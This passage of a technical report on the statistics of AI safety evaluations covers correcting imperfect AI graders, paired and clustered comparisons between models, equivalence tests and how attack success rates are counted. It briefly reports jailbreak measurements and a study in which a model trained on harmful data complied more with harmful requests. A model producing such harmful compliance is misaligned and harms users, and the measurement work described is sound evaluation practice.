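Lowering specificity by one percentage point halves the estimate in the middle column but hardly changes the one in the right column. When failures are rare, sensitivity matters much less than specificity. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the 2.3% estimate only to 2.6%.

Real graders can be much less specific than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports a human check of 500 of an AI grader's labels. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 86%. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related content, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. If a model failed 1% of the time, a grader with these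 error rates would report a failure rate of about 14.5%.

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its group of AI graders passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Graders with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but the benchmark's reported unsafe rate under attack is only 18.65%. The formula therefore gives a corrected unsafe rate of −42%, which is impossible. A possible explanation is that the responses people checked included unusually many borderline cases.

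### Uncertainty about the grader

The calibration set is a sample, so its estimates of sensitivity and specificity have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include these in the variance of the corrected rate. Let f be the flagged rate among n responses, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of truly unsafe and truly safe responses in the calibration set. Then the variance is approximately

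[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − u)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + u² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term is the usual sampling error of the flagged rate, and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by (Se + Sp − 1)² enlarges all three, most of all for a poor grader. If n is 1,000 in the 5% example, the results are:

| What the evaluator knows about the grader | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
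|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and assumes it is perfect | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Exact sensitivity and specificity | 2.3% | 0.8 points | 0.7% to 3.9% |
| Estimates from 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe responses | 2.3% | 1.0 points | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Estimates from 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 0% to 6.4% |

The interval in the top row is one of the narrowest and excludes the corrected estimate. In the bottom row, uncertainty about specificity contributes 85% of the variance. Grading a million more responses would reduce the standard error in that row only from 2.1 to 1.9 points, so the evaluator should label more safe responses instead. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary results to each estimate, as the Agresti-Coull interval does, which makes the bottom interval 0% to 5.8%. All these intervals assume that the responses are unrelated. If the prompts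 come in families, the clustered variance should replace f(1 − f)/n.

The evaluator might do better without the AI grader. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from a model with a 2.3% failure rate, the standard error would be 1.1 points, half the standard error in the bottom row, which used the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which corrected AI grading does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited AI-graded responses and a large, randomly drawn calibration set. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for corrected AI grading to do better when half of all responses are unsafe, 98% when 2.3% are unsafe and 99% when 1% are.

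*Prediction-powered inference* instead takes the AI grader's average over all responses and adds the average difference between human and AI labels on a random sample that has both. A refined version, PPI++, gives less weight to the AI labels when they predict the human ones poorly. In the example, adding 1,000 AI-graded responses to the 200 human labels would lower the standard error from 1.1 to about 0.9 points. Arawjo considers an AI grader worthwhile when the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4. For the grader in the example, it would be 0.36 despite 97% accuracy, because failures are rare. Lee and colleagues point out that the basic version of the method can be biased if the failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the test. The correction formula allows such a difference as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

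### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

A developer may need to show only that the failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a flagged rate. With the example grader, a model exactly at a 5% limit would have an expected flagged rate of 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05, or 7.35%. The evaluator then subtracts 1.645 standard errors from this rate to get a threshold. The standard error is calculated as if the model were exactly at the limit, and it includes the uncertainty about the grader. If the observed flagged rate is below the threshold, the evaluator certifies that the model meets the limit. A model that doesn't meet the limit has at most about a 5% chance of being certified.

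With 1,000 graded responses and a calibration set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones, the cutoff for the flagged rate is 4.35%, so the model with a flagged rate of 5% fails even though its estimated failure rate of 2.3% is well below the limit. If the calibration set has 1,000 safe responses instead of 100, the cutoff rises to 5.7% and the model passes. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 6.0%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

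For a limit of 1%, the smaller calibration set gives a cutoff of 0.9%. Even a perfectly safe model would usually exceed this cutoff, because the grader would mistakenly flag about 3% of its responses.

Feng and colleagues also derive when their test has more power than a test that uses only human labels. For the 5% limit and a true failure rate of 2.3%, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need specificity above about 99% to give that advantage. In their experiments on toxic comments and on answers to harmful questions, their test did better than human labels alone when the grader was good. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still, but they give less information about what kind of error the grader makes.

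The main simulation used a limit of 25%, much higher than most safety evaluators would accept. The method also relies on normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge can be inaccurate for rare failures or tiny calibration sets. They suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for such cases. The evaluator also needs to use separate data for choosing the grader and for estimating its error rates. Otherwise, the chosen grader will tend to seem more accurate than it is.

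### Why more responses do not fix disagreement between graders

Without human labels, an evaluator can still measure how much the result depends on the choice of AI grader. Messing (2026) did this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four AI models produced 141 usable responses, and three AI graders labelled each response repeatedly under several wordings of the grading instructions. About 94% of the labels were "safe". Messing then used a mixed-effects model to split the variance of the average safe rate into its sources.

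| Source of variance | Share | Shrinks with more |
|---|---|---|
| Some graders are more lenient overall | 43.8% | graders |
| Responses differ in how safe they are | 20.8% | responses |
| Graders disagree about particular responses | 16.7% | responses or graders |
| Changes of wording affect graders differently | 12.4% | wordings or graders |

A lenient grader is lenient across all responses, so grading more of them doesn't average out its leniency. Suppose the rates at which graders mark responses safe have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 141 independent responses and a 94% pass rate, the ordinary standard error is also 2 points, so the total standard error with one grader is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. Using a hundred times as many responses would lower the total only to 2.0 points, while using three graders on the original 141 would lower it to 2.3. Doing both would lower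 it to 1.2. In Messing's data, the sources of error that don't shrink with more responses make up at least 56% of the variance, so even unlimited responses would cut the standard error by at most about a quarter.

Messing reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the paper's safety and political-annotation applications. For the safety data, Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Running every combination, including eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

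These percentages are rough. If graders' leniency follows a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three graders will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time. Messing's formula also divides the squared differences between graders by three instead of two, which makes the estimated variance between graders a third too small on average. The three grader-related shares add up to 73% of the total for the full panel and 68% to 83% when any one grader is dropped, but this check can't show how a fourth grader would behave. The 141 responses answer only 36 prompts, so the share due to responses may be too low.

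The model is linear, although the labels are ones and zeros. It assumes that a strict grader lowers the chance of a "safe" label by as many percentage points for a clear refusal as for a borderline answer. Strictness probably matters much more for borderline answers. A logistic version gave a similar breakdown for MMLU, but that test has an answer key and no AI graders, so this result is weak evidence about the safety data.

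The interval has to include the variance from graders' differences in leniency if the claim is about what any reasonable grader would find. It can leave that variance out if the claim is only about the share of responses that three named graders consider safe, because using the same graders again would reproduce the differences. Messing's intervals include it, and in simulations where the target was the fixed panel, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. Neither kind of interval covers errors that all the graders share, which only comparison with human labels or known answers can reveal.

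### When a shared grader's error cancels

A grader that is equally strict with two models affects both pass rates, so much of its error cancels when the evaluator compares them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, then

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

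False alarms on safe responses cancel out when one observed failure rate is subtracted from the other, but the observed gap is still smaller than the true one. For A and B, the example grader would reduce a true gap of 4.6 percentage points to the observed 4. The corrected failure rates are 9.2% for A and 4.6% for B, so B fails 50% less often than A, compared with 36% less often according to the raw labels. If the grader's error rates are known, correcting for them increases the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the evidence for a difference is as weak as before.

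The error doesn't cancel if the grader's error rates differ between the models. Suppose A often refuses a request and then explains why it is dangerous, and the grader sometimes misclassifies the explanation as help, as in *SARSteer*. If the specificity is 93% for A and 97% for B, the corrected failure rates are 4.8% and 4.6%, so almost all of the observed gap comes from the grader. If the specificity for A were 92%, A would be the safer model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a similar example in which two equally vulnerable systems have expected attack success rates of 46% and 60%.

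A grader that agrees closely with people can still create a false gap. In the example, the grader's labels are correct for about 95% of responses, yet they create a false gap of four points. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw AI scores produced too many false positives. With numerical scores, for many agreement measures, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk was also present for pass-fail labels.

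Fiedler found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the key, but two AI graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. One of them accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. PPI++ with human-style labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Some of the disagreement with the key may not be grader error, because the graders judged the models' reasoning without seeing the final answers, and a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

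An evaluator therefore needs to measure the grader's error rates separately for each model. To estimate the difference in specificity between models A and B to within four percentage points, people would need to label more than 200 safe responses from each.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates how far this problem limits benchmarks with AI graders. Nine graders gave scores from 0 to 5 to 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt settings. Some graders favoured particular systems, and this grader-by-system variance doesn't shrink with more items. With one grader and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores can rise only to

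system variance / (system variance + grader-by-system variance)

For MT-Bench, a test of conversation, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine graders as the reference group and 0.80 with the six current ones. However many items it scored, a single grader therefore fell short of the conventional standard of 0.8 with the group of nine and narrowly missed it with the group of six. Using MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers reduced the number of graders needed to meet that standard from 18 to 3 on the same prompts, so improving the rubric can cost less than adding graders.

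Asking graders which of two responses was better raised the ceiling to 0.99. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first, so evaluators have to test both orders. Anand's study measured response quality, and the ceilings may differ for pass-fail safety labels. Choosing the better of two responses also can't establish a failure rate, because both might be unsafe.

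### Estimating models and graders together

Evaluators can estimate the differences between AI models and between graders in one regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. For pass-fail labels, a version with all the relevant terms would be

log-odds of a pass label = model effect + grader effect + grader-by-model effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect

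The grader effect is a grader's overall leniency. The grader-by-model effect is any extra leniency towards one AI model, such as a model from the grader's own family, and is the effect that can reverse a comparison between models. The grader-by-item effect identifies prompts that graders interpret differently. With several human and several AI graders, the regression can treat each group as draws from its own distribution and estimate the average difference between the groups.

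The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one simulated example from Dubois and colleagues, the graders differed mainly in strictness. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which alone would suggest that the scores were mostly noise, but agreement was much higher after the researchers corrected for each grader's overall leniency. An evaluator in this situation could change the strict grader's instructions instead of replacing the grader.

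The published examples use simulated data, mostly scores from 1 to 10. The AI Security Institute's summary of the method, *LLM judges on trial*, confirms that it also works for pass-fail grades. The regression for item differences has no term for the individual response, so it treats three grades of one response as if they were grades of three separate responses. Evaluators should add a random effect for each response, because without one the intervals for differences between AI models will be too narrow.

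The regression also describes grading errors differently from the correction formula. In the regression, a stricter grader that lowers the log-odds of a pass label by one would reduce a 60% chance of a pass to 36% but a 99.9% chance only to 99.7%, so its extra flags would fall mostly on borderline responses. The correction formula applies the same specificity to every safe response, however clear the refusal. An evaluator can find out which method fits a grader better by checking the false alarms in the calibration set. The formula fits better if they are clear refusals flagged at random, and the regression if they are borderline answers.

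## When do the data show that one model is safer than another?

In the invented test, 93% of model B's responses passed, compared with 89% of model A's. Even if every label is correct, the strength of the evidence that B is safer depends on the standard error of that four-percentage-point gap. Evaluators can calculate this standard error in several ways that give very different answers.

### Four standard errors for one gap

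In the table, z is the gap divided by its standard error. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally safe models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Analysis | Standard error | z | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all responses | 1.8 points | 2.2 | 0.5 to 7.5 points |
| Average by prompt, treat the models as unrelated | 3.3 points | 1.2 | −2.4 to 10.4 points |
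| Pair by prompt | 1.75 points | 2.3 | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| Pair by prompt, cluster by family | 3.9 points | 1.0 | −3.6 to 11.6 points |

The pooled analysis treats each model's 500 responses as independent and adds the two variances. The standard error of the difference is √(0.89 × 0.11/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500), or 1.8 points. This would be correct if each model had answered a separate set of 500 unrelated prompts, once each.

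Averaging by prompt replaces the five runs of each prompt with one pass rate. These rates have a standard deviation of 25 points across A's 100 prompts and 21 points across B's, so the averages have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1 points. Combining them as √(2.5² + 2.1²) gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference between the averages. This would be correct if A and B had answered two separate sets of 100 unrelated prompts.

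The paired analysis subtracts A's pass rate from B's on each prompt. The difference is zero on 80 prompts, +40 points on 15 and −40 points on 5. Its standard deviation is 17.5 points, which divided by √100 gives a standard error of 1.75 points. This standard error would be correct if the 100 prompts were unrelated.

The 100 prompts are not independent, because the evaluator produced them by rewording 20 requests. By family, the difference is zero for 16 families, +40 points for three and −40 points for one, an average of 4 points. The spread is almost the same as before, but the evaluator now has to divide it by √20 instead of √100, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. If the claim is that B is more likely than A to refuse harmful requests of this kind, only this analysis fits the way the evaluator built the test, and the data do not establish the claim.

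The data do support the narrower claim that B is more accurate on these exact 100 prompts. The standard error from run noise alone is 1.2 points, so B's lead is 3.4 standard errors from zero.

The pooled and prompt-paired analyses give nearly the same answer only because the pooled analysis makes two mistakes that happen to nearly cancel. Counting repeated runs as new prompts makes the variance about 3.3 times too small, and ignoring that both models answered the same prompts makes it about 3.5 times too large. If the evaluator had run every prompt 50 times and found the same pass rates, the pooled standard error would have dropped to 0.6 points and z would have risen to 7.0, while the prompt-paired figures would not have changed.

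### Why pairing helps

Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' pass rates on item i, and d̄ the average difference over n items. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The same number comes from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores across items:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

For A and B, r is 0.72 across prompts, because both models pass the same 80 prompts every time and fail only on the others. A test with unusually hard prompts would lower both pass rates, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part of the drop. The last term reduces the variance of the difference from 10.8 to 3.1 squared points, a reduction of 7.7, so the standard error is 1.75 points.

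Pairing does not cancel run noise, so it helps most when the evaluator has also averaged over several runs. In Miller's example of two models with a correlation of 0.5 and no run noise, pairing cuts the variance by a third. A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, though Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models.

The standard error of B's lead is 3.9 points when the analysis pairs the two models' results and treats families as clusters. Without pairing, it would be 7.3 points.

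Readers who have only two published percentages cannot pair the results, so they have to use the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the standard error of the difference when both models answered the same items. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

### One run per item: McNemar's test

With one run per item, each item has four possible outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only B passes or only A passes. The items on which the models agree don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of items that only B passes and c the number that only A passes, then

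z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If A and B are equally safe, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. When there are few disagreements, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using z. Chandrahas's software library does this when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

Suppose the evaluator had run each of the 100 prompts once. At the recorded pass rates, a typical result would be six prompts that only B passes and two that only A passes. This gives z = 1.4. The exact p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally safe, is 0.29.

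With one run per prompt, a lead of four prompts can never be significant at the 5% level. Even if the models disagree on only four prompts and all four favour B, four tosses of a fair coin would all match 12.5% of the time. B would need at least six disagreements in its favour, even with none against it.

McNemar's test assumes that items are unrelated. When a test is built from families of items, an evaluator can apply the same logic to whole families with a permutation test, which flips the sign of each family's difference at random and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. A and B differ in only four of the 20 families, with three favouring B and one favouring A. Of the 16 ways to assign the signs, ten give a split at least that uneven, so the p-value is 0.63. Even if all four had favoured B, the p-value would have been 0.125. The models differ on too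 few requests for any result to be convincing.

### The gain on real evaluations

Wang measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

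In another of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same model, and one seemed to pull ahead on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. A paired analysis gave z = 1.7, and a paired analysis that also averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave z = 3.5.

Wang also found that when a test has one run per item, the paired standard error of a gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large. For the invented prompts with one run each, this rule of thumb gives 3.1 points and a direct calculation gives 2.9. Like Wang's other results, the rule does not account for related items, so an evaluator who used it on the invented test with n = 100 would still be ignoring the families.

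The paired variance also determines how large a test needs to be. Let V be the variance of the difference on one item and δ the smallest gap that matters. To find a gap of that size 80% of the time at the 5% level, Miller's formula requires

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

independent items, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With V = 1/9 and a gap of three points, n is 969, which is the basis for Miller's advice to write at least 1,000 questions. For A and B, V is 0.030 between families, so finding a true four-point gap would take about 150 unrelated requests. With the 20 it has, the test can reliably find only gaps of about 11 points.

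Comparing models on rare failures requires much larger tests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. In Kaplan's data, correlation between paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

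### Overlapping intervals

If two models' confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference between the models is significant. The difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap, so readers who check only for overlap, as many do, can miss it.

Two pass rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the rates are independent and have the same standard error, s. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the rates exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the gap is only √2 × s, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Requiring the intervals not to overlap amounts to using a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

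Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the results is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.03. Concluding from overlap that a difference isn't significant is a common enough mistake in biology that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns authors and reviewers about it. In simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to a proper test at the 5% level.

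Pairing makes the overlap check even less reliable. If the 100 invented prompts were unrelated, A's interval would run from 84% to 94% and B's from 89% to 97%. Each interval contains the other model's pass rate, which for independent estimates would guarantee a p-value above 0.05. But the paired interval for B's lead, 0.6 to 7.4 points, excludes zero. Differences in prompt difficulty that affect both models widen the separate intervals, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt removes that shared variation.

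In HiBayES, the Bayesian regression framework, Luettgau and colleagues compare models mainly by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. They conclude that two models differ if the intervals don't overlap, call a partial overlap inconclusive, and call the models equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The differences they report are well supported. On DS-1000, a coding test, the intervals for two models were far apart, at 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. But the rule would miss many smaller differences that a direct comparison would find.

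The rule for equivalence is worse, because small tests make it easier to call two models equivalent. Suppose one model passes 930 of 1,000 unrelated prompts, with an interval of about 91% to 94%, and another passes 18 of 20, with an interval of 70% to 97%. The rule calls them equivalent because the narrow interval lies inside the wide one. Yet the second model could still fail 30% of the time, more than four times as often as the first. Testing the second model on more prompts would narrow its interval, and the rule might then no longer call the models equivalent.

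An evaluator can use the same framework to compare two models by subtracting one model's value from the other's in every sample from the posterior distribution. The evaluator can then report the interval for the difference.

### Showing that two models are about equally safe

If the gap between two models' pass rates isn't statistically significant, that is only weak evidence that they are equally safe, since a small evaluation can miss even a large gap. An *equivalence test* can show that the true gap is smaller than a chosen margin, though no test can show that it is exactly zero.

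Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests. The evaluator chooses a margin Δ in advance and then has to reject two possibilities: that the first model leads by at least Δ, and that the second does. With a normal approximation, this requires

(d̄ + Δ)/SE > 1.645 and (d̄ − Δ)/SE < −1.645

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side is a separate test at the 5% level.

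With a margin of five points and the family-clustered standard error of 3.9, B's four-point lead gives (4 + 5)/3.9 = 2.3 and (4 − 5)/3.9 = −0.3. The second condition fails, and the 90% interval runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points. The invented data therefore show neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent, a result Lakens calls undetermined. If A and B were equally safe, the evaluator would need about 105 unrelated requests to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than five points.

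The condition that does hold suggests that B is at most five points worse than A. A developer who wants to replace A with B may need only this one-sided claim. However, the normal approximation is rough when only four families show any difference.

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Wang points out that with enough runs on a fixed set of questions, the difference between a model with 61% accuracy and one with 60% will become statistically significant, so evaluators need a separate standard for how large a gap must be to matter.

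The margin should be based on how much harm a difference would do. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their study has the power to detect. That is a poor choice for a safety test, because a smaller test would have a more lenient margin.

Kaplan applied equivalence bounds to a safety evaluation structured much like the invented one. It had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources or role. Kaplan compared two versions of the open model Qwen3.5-9B, one trained on data in which 75% of the medical advice was subtly harmful and the other on data in which all of it was correct. The analysis paired their replies by paraphrase and resampled whole questions to get the intervals. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores differed by 1.2 points, and Kaplan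 could bound the difference within three points in either direction. That bound doesn't account for differences between servers, which shifted an unchanged model's score by up to about three points.

Kaplan used five points as a reference but had not fixed that margin before the measurements. Publishing the bound partly makes up for this, because readers can compare it with their own margin. The bound applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning switched off, the same two versions differed by 30 points.

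### Comparing many models

If an evaluator tests every pair of models in a table at the 5% level, some pairs will probably look different by chance, even if all the models are equally safe. A table of six models has 15 pairs, and a table of ten has 45. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, and at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but tests that share models tend to produce false positives together.

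The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 15 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.0033. This reduced the simulated error rate to 4%. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. An evaluator can also start with a single test of whether any of the models differ, which had an error rate of 5% in the simulation.

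Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions and found accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and three remained significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a mixed-effects regression with a random effect for each question (p = 0.0034, with a cutoff of 0.0033), so its significance depended on which of two reasonable analyses was used.

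Rankings on much larger tests have the same problem. Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, each on 14,042 questions, and used Holm's method to correct for testing all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas could not pair the models' results question by question because those results were not public. Pairing would probably have confirmed more of the gaps.

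Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the evaluator chose the comparison. A developer who planned to compare one new model with its predecessor needs no correction, because that is a single comparison. Someone who looks through a table of six models and picks out the largest gap has in effect made 15 comparisons. If A and B were two of six models compared this way, B's lead would not be significant even in the pooled analysis, because its p-value of 0.027 is well above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

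### What partial pooling does about multiple comparisons

Estimating all the parameters in one regression does not by itself remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons, although Luettgau and colleagues give simultaneous estimation as the reason their framework needs no correction. A regression with a fixed effect for each model also estimates everything at once, and its pairwise comparisons produce as many false positives as separate tests do.

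Partial pooling helps if the regression treats the models' own effects as random. If all the models are equally safe, the estimated differences between them then shrink almost to zero, and few look convincing. Partial pooling also corrects the largest observed gap, which tends to be exaggerated.

Partial pooling and Bonferroni give different results for the accuracies in Mandujano Reyes's table. The variance of the accuracies across the six models is about 3.7 squared points, of which noise explains roughly 0.85. The remaining 77% reflects real differences, so partial pooling would shrink every gap to about 77% of its observed size and every standard error to about 88%. The largest gap would fall from 5.3 points to 4.1, but all five differences that were significant before correction would still have 95% intervals that exclude zero. Under Bonferroni, only three remain significant.

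The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false claim, whatever the true differences are. Partial pooling gives intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average, provided that the models' true levels follow the assumed distribution. With six models, the evaluator can estimate the spread of that distribution only roughly, and with two, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Neither method accounts for comparisons that the evaluator made but left out of the analysis.

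The overlap rule in HiBayES also gives some protection against false positives from multiple comparisons, though it wasn't designed to. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, requiring that the intervals not overlap is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons.

### Points, ratios and odds

The size of a difference also depends on the scale. An evaluator can subtract one model's pass rate from the other's, divide one failure rate by the other, or divide one model's odds of failing by the other's, which gives the *odds ratio*.

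| Pass rates | Difference | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 93% and 89% (B and A) | 4 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 54% and 50% | 4 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A fall in the pass rate from 99% to 98% doubles the failure rate, and so does a fall from 80% to 60%. But the first adds one failure per 100 requests and the second adds 20. This difference matters to a user who sends a million similar requests. The ratio of the failure rates is more informative about whether a safeguard has become weaker, especially when both models fail rarely.

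A logistic regression estimates the odds ratio, which has the advantage of treating passes and failures symmetrically. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of failure rates when failures are rare but larger when they are common, so readers who mistake it for a ratio of rates will then overestimate the difference. Kaplan reports that one model complied with 38% of harmful requests after harmful training and 13% before, and describes this as three times as often. The odds ratio for the same figures is 4.1.

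A constant odds ratio also produces different gaps in pass rate on tests of different difficulty. If B's log-odds of passing are always 0.5 higher than A's, B leads by 12 percentage points on prompts that A passes half the time and by 0.4 points on prompts that A passes 99% of the time. Adding easy prompts to a test therefore shrinks the gap in pass rate, even if the models stay the same.

Comparing failure rates by difference or by ratio rarely changes whether a gap is significant, because two models with the same failure rate have a difference of zero and a ratio of one. The choice matters much more for an equivalence test. If the old model fails 1% of the time, a margin of one percentage point would allow a new model to fail almost twice as often. When failures are rare, an evaluator should set the margin as a ratio or use a much smaller number of percentage points.

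Ratios can also make weak evidence sound alarming. If one model fails 2 of 100 prompts and another fails 1, the first has failed twice as often, but an unpaired comparison needs about 2,300 unrelated prompts per model to reliably tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate. In the invented test, A failed 1.6 times as often as B. Treating families as clusters gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.9 for that ratio, so A's true failure rate could be almost four times B's or well below it.

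## Which comparisons mislead even when the error bars are right?

A and B answered the same prompts under the same settings, and one grader labelled both. Published rates often come from tests with different prompts, settings and graders. A confidence interval does not show whether two rates estimate the same quantity.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, sets two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each observed rate must measure the quantity it is meant to measure (*measurement validity*). The paper gives the analogy of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. More patients would narrow the intervals, but the comparison would still be worthless.

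Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to define the quantity by stating what counts as a harmful response, which population of harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker can do. Evaluators also need a rule for combining several attempts at one request. Kaur makes the similar point that changing the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes the measured rate even if the AI model stays the same.

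### Four attack success rates from one table

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, not the share of attacks. When there are several attempts per request, the result depends on how the evaluator counts them. The invented data give four different rates for each model:

| A request counts as a success for the attacker if | A | B |
|---|---|---|
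| one attempt succeeds (average over the five runs) | 11% | 7% |
| any of the five attempts succeeds | 20% | 10% |
| most of the five attempts succeed | 5% | 10% |
| all five attempts succeed | 5% | 0% |

Model A looks worse than Model B under three of the four rules and better under the fourth. If one developer published A's single-attempt rate of 11% and another published B's any-of-five rate of 10%, readers would wrongly conclude that the models are about equally safe.

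Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known study of attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. But its own method chose from 392 responses to each request, while the established method had only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The established method had generated 500 candidate prompts per request, so the study could have given it 392 attempts too.

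Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack template worked, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If there are two templates and each works on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Choosing the best template and reporting its success rate on the same prompts also inflates that rate. Suppose 20 templates each have a true success rate of 10%, and their results are independent. On a test with 100 prompts, the best will score about 16% on average, through luck alone. An evaluator with stored results can avoid this by choosing the template on half the prompts and reporting its rate on the other half.

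### Why the spread between prompts matters

If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The rate for a whole test is the average of this chance over its prompts.

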